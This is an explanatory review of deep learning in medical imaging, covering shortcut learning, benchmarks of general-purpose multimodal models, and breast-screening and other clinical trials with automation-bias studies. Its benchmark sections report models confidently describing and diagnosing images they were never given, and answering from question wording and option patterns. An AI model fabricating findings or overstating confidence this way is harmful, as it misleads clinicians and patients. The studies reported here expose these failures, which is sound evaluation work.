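Rebalancing is a good test because it changes only how often the network is trained on each kind of film. It raised the AUC on reversed films from 0.46 to 0.84, so a network that learns from correlations can learn the disease when signs of disease are the better predictor in the data. Kina and Petersen's rescaling shows that a network can learn these signs even from lopsided data. Müller and Berens also cite the published version of DeGrave and colleagues' study as evidence that selecting films carefully can improve results at new hospitals, even when fewer films remain. These results are evidence against the idea that deep learning can only pick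 up coincidences.

If 75% of patients with chest drains have a collapsed lung, a network that ignores the drain will usually make worse predictions on the training films, so training does not discourage the shortcut. Marcus is right that more films from the same hospitals would not help, as in the portable-scanner example. Removing one shortcut may not be enough either. Müller and Berens warn that a network can switch to another.

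Different data can help, depending on where the shortcut comes from. The side markers predicted COVID-19 only because of how researchers had assembled the collections, so films of sick and healthy patients from the same machines would break that link. Drains predict collapsed lungs because doctors use them as treatment, and researchers have found the same drain gap in films from both the NIH and Stanford, so pooling films from more hospitals is unlikely to remove it. Developers would have to give extra weight to untreated collapsed lungs and to patients whose drains remain after the lung has recovered.

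To do that, they have to know that drains are a problem. In Müller and Berens's benchmark and in Kina and Petersen's experiments, people chose which feature the network should not rely on, and the methods needed labels for that feature. The network could use this causal knowledge but had not learned it from the films. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such labels are often incomplete or missing, and that some methods need fewer of them because they give extra weight to films that are difficult for the network. More varied data can weaken a shortcut that nobody has noticed, but only if the shortcut's link with the disease differs between hospitals.

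## Benchmarks of general-purpose models on medical images

Most of the networks tested at new hospitals give a score for each disease on a fixed list. A multimodal model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, accepts both images and text and answers in words. One part of the network converts patches of the image into lists of numbers. A language model then processes these numbers with the question and predicts the answer piece by piece. Developers train such models on broad collections of text and pictures, so users can ask about diseases beyond a fixed list and include the patient's age, symptoms and test results with the image.

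In principle, general-purpose models meet two of Marcus's 2018 objections. A model trained on medical textbooks has prior knowledge, and it can draw inferences from the patient's history as well as the image. But it can also use that knowledge to answer without using the image. If a question mentions a fever and a productive cough, "pneumonia" is a good guess whatever the image shows. A benchmark full of such questions would measure medical knowledge more than the ability to read images.

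### Results from late 2026

In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (October 2026), Yang, Vrettos and colleagues tested four models on 86 public medical tasks without training them on any of the tasks. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, are fast variants that skip written reasoning and return a probability for each possible answer. The table gives the average AUC, using the best model for each task.

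| Kind of task | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0.94 |
| Information stated in a text | 0.93 |
| Clinical judgement from a text | 0.83 |
| Scan type, body part and image quality | 0.89 |
| Findings on two-dimensional images | 0.84 |
| Findings on CT and MRI scans | 0.69 |

When a chest X-ray report stated the findings, the best model identified them with an AUC of 1.00. It did far worse when it had to find abnormalities in the scans themselves. The best AUC was 0.90 for bleeding in the brain on CT, but 0.59 for neck fractures and 0.54 for blood clots in the lungs, which is close to guessing.

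The test design may explain some of the poor CT results. The models received one slice at a time, and for yes-or-no questions the researchers used the highest probability from any slice. Under this rule, a model that wrongly flagged 1% of healthy slices at random would flag 63% of healthy scans with 100 slices. The lack of written reasoning seems to matter less. The ordinary GPT-6 Luna, which can reason before answering, was only 4.3 percentage points more accurate on a sample of text and two-dimensional imaging tasks.

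The best of the four models matched or beat the best published result on 13 of 26 text tasks but only 8 of 35 imaging tasks. Many of the purpose-built imaging systems had probably been trained on images from the collections used for testing, an advantage they would lose at a new hospital. The comparison therefore shows that the general models are less accurate on those collections, but it doesn't show that they generalise worse.

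*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) offers a more useful comparison for that purpose. Neuro-VL, a multimodal model trained on nearly one million neuroimaging studies from routine care, outperformed leading general-purpose models on both internal and international data. It also resisted misleading clinical assumptions more reliably than leading models from OpenAI and Google. Hollon notes that general-purpose models lack access to private clinical scans. These results come from Neuro-VL's own developers, but they fit Marcus's claim about training distributions, since the general-purpose models' broad knowledge did not make up for a lack of relevant scans.

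### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The current version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and asks for a confidence rating with each diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the top-scoring of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

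Google's Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. But two equally accurate readers can get very different scores, because a fully confident answer gains 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose two readers would each get 120 of the 200 cases right. One answers every case with full confidence and finishes with 400 points. The other says "I don't know" in 60 of the 80 cases it would have got wrong, and finishes with 1,000. Several leading models behaved more like the first reader. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine did worse, as they attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

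The scores from the first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* are now useful mainly for showing how quickly models have improved. *RadLE* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 cases: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each reader saw a single image without patient history and had to name the most specific diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct answer. Four radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI's o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. Setting GPT-5 to reason harder raised its score only from 25% to 26%, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

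Within three months, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported scores of 51% through Google's web interface and 57% through its programming interface. It is less clear whether Gemini surpassed the trainees. Datta and colleagues also give the trainees' scores by scan type: 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. These average 56%, not 45%, when weighted by the number of cases. If the scores by scan type are right, Gemini only matched the trainees. Either way, its score was nearly double GPT-5's, so the 2025 results should not be treated as a limit on what such models can do.

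### Questions without their images

Removing an image is a simple way to test whether a model uses it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, such as which type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When given the kind of instructions testers commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

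Asadi and colleagues also repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose heart traces, skin photographs and scans that it had not been given. It often diagnosed heart attacks and melanomas, and diseases together outnumbered normal results and refusals. If an upload fails in a hospital, a doctor could receive an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Some of this accuracy is luck, so the figure overstates how well the models do without them. On VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, the questions are yes-or-no, so a model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would still keep 71% of its accuracy.

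They also trained a small text-only language model on more than 570,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, so the wording of the questions and options must have given away many of the answers. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is flawed, but weaker evidence about the large models, which had not been trained in the same way to exploit its patterns.

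Removing the compromised questions without biasing the benchmark is hard. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240 of the 1,042 questions in a microscopy benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter had apparently kept questions whose correct answers look unlikely from the text, so the fall understates how much the model gained from the images.

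In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had clinicians pick 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that nobody should be able to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them. Guessing would give 20%, so the model was exploiting something other than the image, but the images still added 28 percentage points. The older GPT-4o scored 3% without images because it usually declined to answer, as a hospital would want.

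Newer exam questions show the same pattern. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 exams for entry to specialist training in medicine and other health professions. The best overall score was 94.8%. On questions with images, the odds of a correct answer were about a third of the odds on other questions when the model received the image, and about a ninth when it did not. A model that gets 95% of other questions right would therefore get about 86% of image questions right with the image and 68% without it.

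### Why training permits this

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains the behaviour through the training objective. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest training error L, and θ_text the best weights for a model that ignores the image. If images add little to what the text already reveals, then

L(θ_text) ≤ L(θ*) + ε

for some small ε, so training puts little pressure on the model to look. The training data also never include missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to notice them. When an image is absent, the model can fill the gap with the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. Since people tend to publish images of noteworthy cases, the gap often gets filled with a disease.

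More examples of the same kind won't help, as with Marcus's even numbers. Developers have to add examples where a model that uses the image would give a different answer from one that ignores it, such as questions paired with the wrong image, for which the correct answer is "I can't tell."

Models depend on the image more in some subjects than in others. Across ten kinds of image question, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so a good result on one kind of image is weak evidence of a good result on another.

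### Changed options and altered images

Gu and colleagues also changed the answer options on their 175 questions. When GPT-5 answered without the images, shuffling the options cut its accuracy from 38% to 32%. Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions cut it to 20%, the rate for guessing, so GPT-5 had apparently relied mainly on the familiar set of options.

With the images present, however, shuffling the options raised GPT-5's accuracy slightly, from 66% to 71%, and replacing all the wrong options raised it to 91%. GPT-5 was less brittle here than the paper's summary suggests, although average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

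In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. Gu and colleagues see this as evidence that models rely on learned pairings of image and answer, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. A model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored near zero. GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time, so it was using the images, but unreliably.

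Erasing an abnormality leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so it should be a cleaner test. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) used two image-editing tools for this and included GPT-6 Astra among the models. The answers persisted, as the title says, but the erasures were often imperfect. When specialists checked 36 images from each tool, they still reported the lesion in 16 from one and 17 from the other (44% and 47%), far above the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance. A model that still reports the lesion may be ignoring the image, or it may be detecting traces of the lesion left by the editing.

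### Written reports

Writing a full report tests more of Marcus's argument than answering a multiple-choice question, because the model must give the right place, side and size for each finding. Reports are also much harder to grade. Many metrics count how many words a generated report shares with a radiologist's report. If nine of the ten sentences in the radiologist's report describe normal anatomy and the tenth describes a tumour, a generated report that contains only the first nine still scores well.

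*RadMatch* (2026) demonstrates this problem with a template, one fixed report used for every patient. On one collection of chest CT scans, the text-based metrics ranked the template above every AI model. *RadMatch* instead compares reports finding by finding. By that measure, the best models' reports included between 48% and 60% of the significant findings on chest X-rays, depending on the collection, and at most 38% on CT. Specialised models did best on chest X-rays, while MedGemma 27B, Google's broader medical model, came last on two of the three X-ray collections, partly because it added vague, unsupported findings. Most of the models tested were small or specialised, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

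A grader also needs a way to find omissions when no radiologist has written a report for comparison. *RadRef* (2026) has a model list the findings in the image and then checks which ones the report leaves out. But the checking model may miss the same findings as the model that wrote the report.

Datta and colleagues sorted the mistakes in the models' written reasoning into types, including missed findings, invented findings and findings assigned to the wrong place. One patient had a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, described cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another case, GPT-5 correctly noted signs of overinflated lungs but then called the X-ray normal.

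*ABRA* (2026) tests finding an abnormality separately from recording it correctly. Models had to operate a scan viewer and mark lesions. When the researchers supplied the findings, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00. When the models had to find the lesions themselves, those scores fell to 0.03 and 0.02, and the best of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25. Marcus proposed in 2018 that deep learning handle perception and symbolic systems handle inference, but here the networks carried out the structured procedure almost perfectly and failed at perception.

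There is less evidence about models naming the wrong side of the body or missing changes between scans. *ABRA* reports that models occasionally omitted findings when following several lesions over time. Neuro-VL could compare successive scans to assess how a disease had progressed. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company harrison.ai, describes a test with 497 questions about 105 X-ray cases, including questions about which side a finding is on. Its scores for written answers depend partly on style. Claude Opus 4.7 came last on one measure with 31.9%, possibly because it did not write in the expected radiology format.

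### Leaked questions and selected cases

Test images and their answers may already be in the models' training data. VQA-RAD comes from MedPix, a public teaching collection that also supplied some of harrison.ai's cases. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt significantly raised models' accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns and perhaps some of its answers. Datta and colleagues searched the web for copies of their images and have kept the test private. *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of 32 unusual patient cases, withholds 28 of them for the same reason. However, outsiders can't check whether the withheld cases or their grading are fair.

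A set of hard cases can't predict performance in an ordinary clinic, even if the set is kept secret. Every case in the first RadLE had a diagnosis to find, so the test could not measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy patient. If 900 of 1,000 routine films were normal, a model that reported a finding on one in ten of the normal films would produce 90 false findings. The cases also came without the patient's history, which both radiologists and multimodal models could have used. The gap between radiologists and models could be larger or smaller on common diseases.

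### Broader, but not clearly more dependable

General-purpose models generalise better than single-task classifiers in the range of tasks they can attempt. The fast models that Yang, Vrettos and colleagues tested could attempt every imaging task they were given, whereas a pneumonia classifier can't attempt a brain scan. There is much less evidence that general-purpose models perform better on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. To measure that, researchers would have to compare a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar scans, and outsiders rarely know which scans a commercial model trained on.

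The errors of general-purpose models are probably harder to notice overall, though not in every case. A radiologist can check the claims in a written report, for example by looking at the kidneys when it says both are full of cysts. Some reports also contradict themselves, such as one that describes overinflated lungs and then calls the film normal. But when a report omits a finding, there is no claim to check. Detailed explanations are poor evidence too, since Asadi and colleagues could find no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images and descriptions produced when the image was missing.

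The models' confidence helps only a little in identifying which answers are correct. On imaging tasks, only about 80% of GPT-6 Luna Decisions' most confident answers were correct. Keeping the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 66–70% to 79–91%, depending on the model, which still leaves many mistakes among the cases a busy radiologist would be most tempted to skip. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to rate its confidence in each sentence, so that a radiologist can start with the doubtful ones, but its clinical check covered only 50 reports. Even well-calibrated ratings can't flag a finding that the model left out of the report.

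## Trials in which clinicians read with AI

In a clinic, a doctor sees the software's output next to the scan and can accept or ignore it, so the software's accuracy alone doesn't show whether patients benefit. Finding out requires a trial, and the largest trials have been in breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Most mammograms are normal and many countries are short of radiologists, so software that could do some of the reading would be valuable.

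### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues believed it was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden. All women eligible for screening could take part, and only 172 opted out. A computer randomly assigned each mammogram to one of the two groups after it was taken. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

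In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
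|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They also overruled the software often. The software gave 3,800 women (7.2% of the group) a score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the group. They were instructed to recall the women whose mammograms were in the roughly 1% that the software rated most suspicious, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The trial had no group in which the software read alone, so it can't separate the software's contribution from the radiologists'.

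Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Detecting such tumours is called overdiagnosis. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if it raised the rate by less than 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly meets that standard, but the interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

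Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, so AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared during follow-up. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so, chance aside, most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would otherwise have stayed hidden beyond the follow-up. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they were larger. Others might never have caused trouble, but finding them also raises the measured sensitivity.

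The types of cancer give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into the surrounding tissue) did not increase. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* took the mostly small, invasive tumours as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

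### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI and covered more varied clinics, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites. The researchers wanted to study the software as clinics would adopt it in practice, so they let the 119 radiologists decide for each mammogram whether to use it. They counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used it.

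The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it had a "safety net" that showed a warning and a prompt to look again, but only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear.

Letting radiologists choose when to read with AI caused an unexpected problem. Some read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked useful features such as synchronised zoom. This moved difficult cases into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the imbalance with overlap weighting. For each mammogram, they estimated e, the probability that a radiologist would read it with AI, given which radiologists were reading and whether the software had tagged it as normal. A mammogram read with AI gets weight 1 − e, and one read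 without AI gets weight e. If a pair of radiologists uses AI for 95 of 100 similar mammograms, those 95 count for 0.05 each and the other 5 for 0.95 each, so the pair adds 4.75 to each group's total weight. A pair that splits 100 similar mammograms evenly adds 25 to each, so the result depends mostly on radiologists who used both methods.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw figures | 6.4 | 6.0 |
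| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw figures | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After the correction, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled slightly fewer women. But the raw recall rate was higher with AI, so the claim that AI did not increase recalls depends on the statistical model. When the researchers tested the model by replacing AI with a sham intervention, the difference in detection almost vanished, as it should if the model is sound. This is reassuring, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

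PRAIM is more informative than MASAI about how AI performs across different equipment and software versions. The clinics used mammography machines from five manufacturers, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, so the result is hard to attribute to a single scanner and software version. However, overdiagnosis is a bigger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Reading with AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women. About 60% of these extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was within the margin of error.

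### Colonoscopy, stroke and lung cancer

Trials in other kinds of imaging suggest that AI helps most when a doctor can act on its output immediately. In colonoscopy, software marks possible polyps on the live video. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of this software. In one, with 685 patients, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the other, with 1,058 patients, it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The gain in the first trial was concentrated in growths under 10 mm, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer. A third trial, in four stroke centres, combined automatic detection of blocked brain arteries with group messages to the medical team. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner.

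The clearest negative result comes from chest X-rays. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five English hospital trusts. Software called qXR analysed all of them, and on randomly chosen days it alerted staff to the X-rays it classified as abnormal so that they could report those first. With the alerts, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan stayed at 53 days. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

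The trial tested only the alerts, because radiologists could see the software's findings in both groups. The result is therefore not evidence that the software reads badly. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to CT, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues think that hospitals in the new trial lacked the capacity to act on reports that arrived half a day sooner, in which case alerts from even an accurate network could make no difference to patients.

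### Reading without a doctor

In all of these trials a clinician made the final decision. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the best-known case in which AI makes the decision instead. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, which uses photographs of the eye to decide whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. A pivotal trial is the main study on which a regulator bases its decision. This one enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care offices. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

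The researchers compared the system's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used better photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease. The system flagged 173 of them and cleared 556 of the other 621. After planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. The US Food and Drug Administration then authorised IDx-DR, the first system in any field of medicine that the agency had allowed to diagnose without a clinician checking the image.

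The paper describes the sensitivity as exceeding a target of 85%, but the confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial formally tested only whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept IDx from accessing it until the study ended.

An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop in the clinic to the stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and less selected patients. Marcus and Little warned about this kind of drop in 2019, but the system was still useful. In earlier studies using the same disease scale, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had found between 33% and 73% of cases.

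### How far the results fit Marcus's account

Most of these trials meet the conditions under which Marcus expected deep learning to do well. The questions were narrow, such as whether a breast had a suspicious area or an eye had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR did not check for other diseases, and it did not refer 6 of the 11 people whose photographs showed a possible sign of glaucoma. Training data were plentiful. Vara's networks were trained on more than two million images, and the parts of IDx-DR that detect damage were trained on more than a million image patches. Every site in MASAI used the same model of mammography machine, and every office in the retinopathy trial used the same camera.

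IDx-DR also used a separate algorithm to keep new images close to its training images. The algorithm checked each photograph for focus, exposure and coverage, and prompted the operator to retake poor ones. About 35% of participants needed at least one retake, and 24% needed eye drops to widen their pupils. In Marcus's terms, the staff brought each patient's photograph into the training space before the network classified it. The system gave no result for the 4% of participants for whom they couldn't do this.

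The system's designers also built in medical knowledge. They trained separate detectors for the types of damage that eye doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and used another algorithm to combine the results, instead of training one network to go from photograph to diagnosis. Marcus has long recommended building in this sort of prior knowledge. But the trial did not include a version without it, so it is unclear from this study whether it made the difference.

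The results are harder to reconcile with a stronger reading of Marcus, that deep learning cannot be trusted with medical decisions until it can represent causes or apply explicit rules. Radiologists using Transpara or Vara's software found more cancers, though nothing suggests that either program understands what a tumour is. PRAIM covered five makes of mammography machine. IDx-DR worked in ten ordinary clinics with novice photographers and no doctor checking its results. A system that relies on correlations can evidently be dependable enough for a particular job, especially when the alternative is a tired second reader or, for many people with diabetes, no eye examination.

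In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, however, access to GPT-4 made little difference. According to Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 scored 92% when it worked alone, so the doctors seem to have been limited by how they used the model, not by its ability to handle open-ended cases.

### When the advice is wrong

Marcus and Little's 2019 recommendation to keep deep learning under close human supervision assumes that people will notice its mistakes. Several experiments have tested this assumption by giving radiologists wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

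Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

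| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are not measured against unassisted reading, so they combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right.

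A system can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial system. On the 14 cancers the system missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those images slightly less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

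The system's false alarms had the opposite effect in this study. On 14 normal cases that the system had marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. Some of the marks had low scores, which may have reassured readers. In one normal case, which the system scored between 10% and 35%, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on their own but only two did so with AI. The exact percentages mean little with ten readers and a test set full of AI errors, but the 32-point drop on cancers the system missed is too large to ignore.

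Experience protected readers better against AI errors in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of ratings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of ratings both with and without AI. In a Milan study of mammography, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

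Wrong advice from a person may mislead doctors as much as wrong advice from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Two radiologists who discuss a mammogram can also mislead each other, so the standard protection is to have them read it independently. AI marks that appear before a radiologist has formed an opinion remove that independence. Vara's safety net and the hidden marks in MASAI were attempts to preserve it, although MASAI's radiologists could see the risk score from the start.

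Radiologists can be easily misled by AI and still find more cancers with it, probably because the systems in the trials were seldom wrong. Suppose that AI raises a radiologist's detection rate from 80% to 90% (both invented figures) on the cancers it marks, and lowers it from 71% to 39% on those it misses. If it misses 10 of every 100 cancers, the radiologist gains 9 detections and loses about 3. If it misses 30, the radiologist gains 7 and loses almost 10. With these figures, AI does more harm than good once it misses more than about 24% of cancers. If an unfamiliar scanner makes a network miss more cancers, a radiologist who has learned to rely on it will also miss more of them, so Marcus's safeguard, human review, is weakest when the hospital needs it most.

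People make the opposite mistake as well. In the English chest X-ray trial, 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had a film that the software called abnormal and the radiology report called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both had called the film abnormal. The software may have flagged something other than the tumour, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the people reporting. Those people also had good reason to be sceptical. Expert reviewers looked at 26,505 films on which the software and the report disagreed, and recommended action on 4,994 of them, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, apparently by including 1,756 films that nobody reviewed.)

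PRAIM offers a rough test of what human review adds. The safety net prompted radiologists to reconsider mammograms that turned out to show 204 cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, but they recalled 1,905 women from that group to do so. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is a calculation, not a trial result, and it can't count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. But it suggests that having radiologists read every mammogram is not always the best use of their time.

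### Which readers gain

Averages can hide large differences between radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 140 radiologists on 324 chest X-ray cases. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, with and without AI. The researchers measured error as the distance between each answer and the reference probability. Without AI, the average error ranged from about 6 points for the best radiologist to 14 for the worst.

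After the researchers adjusted for chance variation, AI reduced error by an average of 0.47 points among the half of radiologists who responded best to it, and increased error by 0.36 points among the other half. The overall gain was therefore close to zero. Individual changes were larger on some questions, such as whether a film was abnormal at all, where one radiologist's error fell by 5.6 points and another's rose by 8.9, though these extremes partly reflect chance.

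Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI all failed to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. So did their skill without AI, although many people assume that weaker readers gain most. Weaker readers seemed to gain more when Yu, Moehring and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who does badly on them through bad luck will usually do better the second time, with or without AI. The AI's accuracy did matter, because larger errors in its predictions led to worse readings.

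Other reader studies have produced conflicting results on the average effect. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. The study involved 12 radiologists from ten institutions, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* (2025). But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. Some variation is expected if the benefit depends on the software, how it presents results and who uses it.

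### Other machines, patients and years

A trial tests one version of a system on particular equipment and patients. Hernström and colleagues list MASAI's use of one make of mammography machine and one AI product as limitations. They also note that Swedish radiologists recall few women by international standards, and that the trial did not record race or ethnicity. Although the trial succeeded, only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, when the software's settings should have put about a tenth in each score group. In a programme where 20% scored 10, many more mammograms would need two radiologists to read them, and much of the reduction in workload would disappear.

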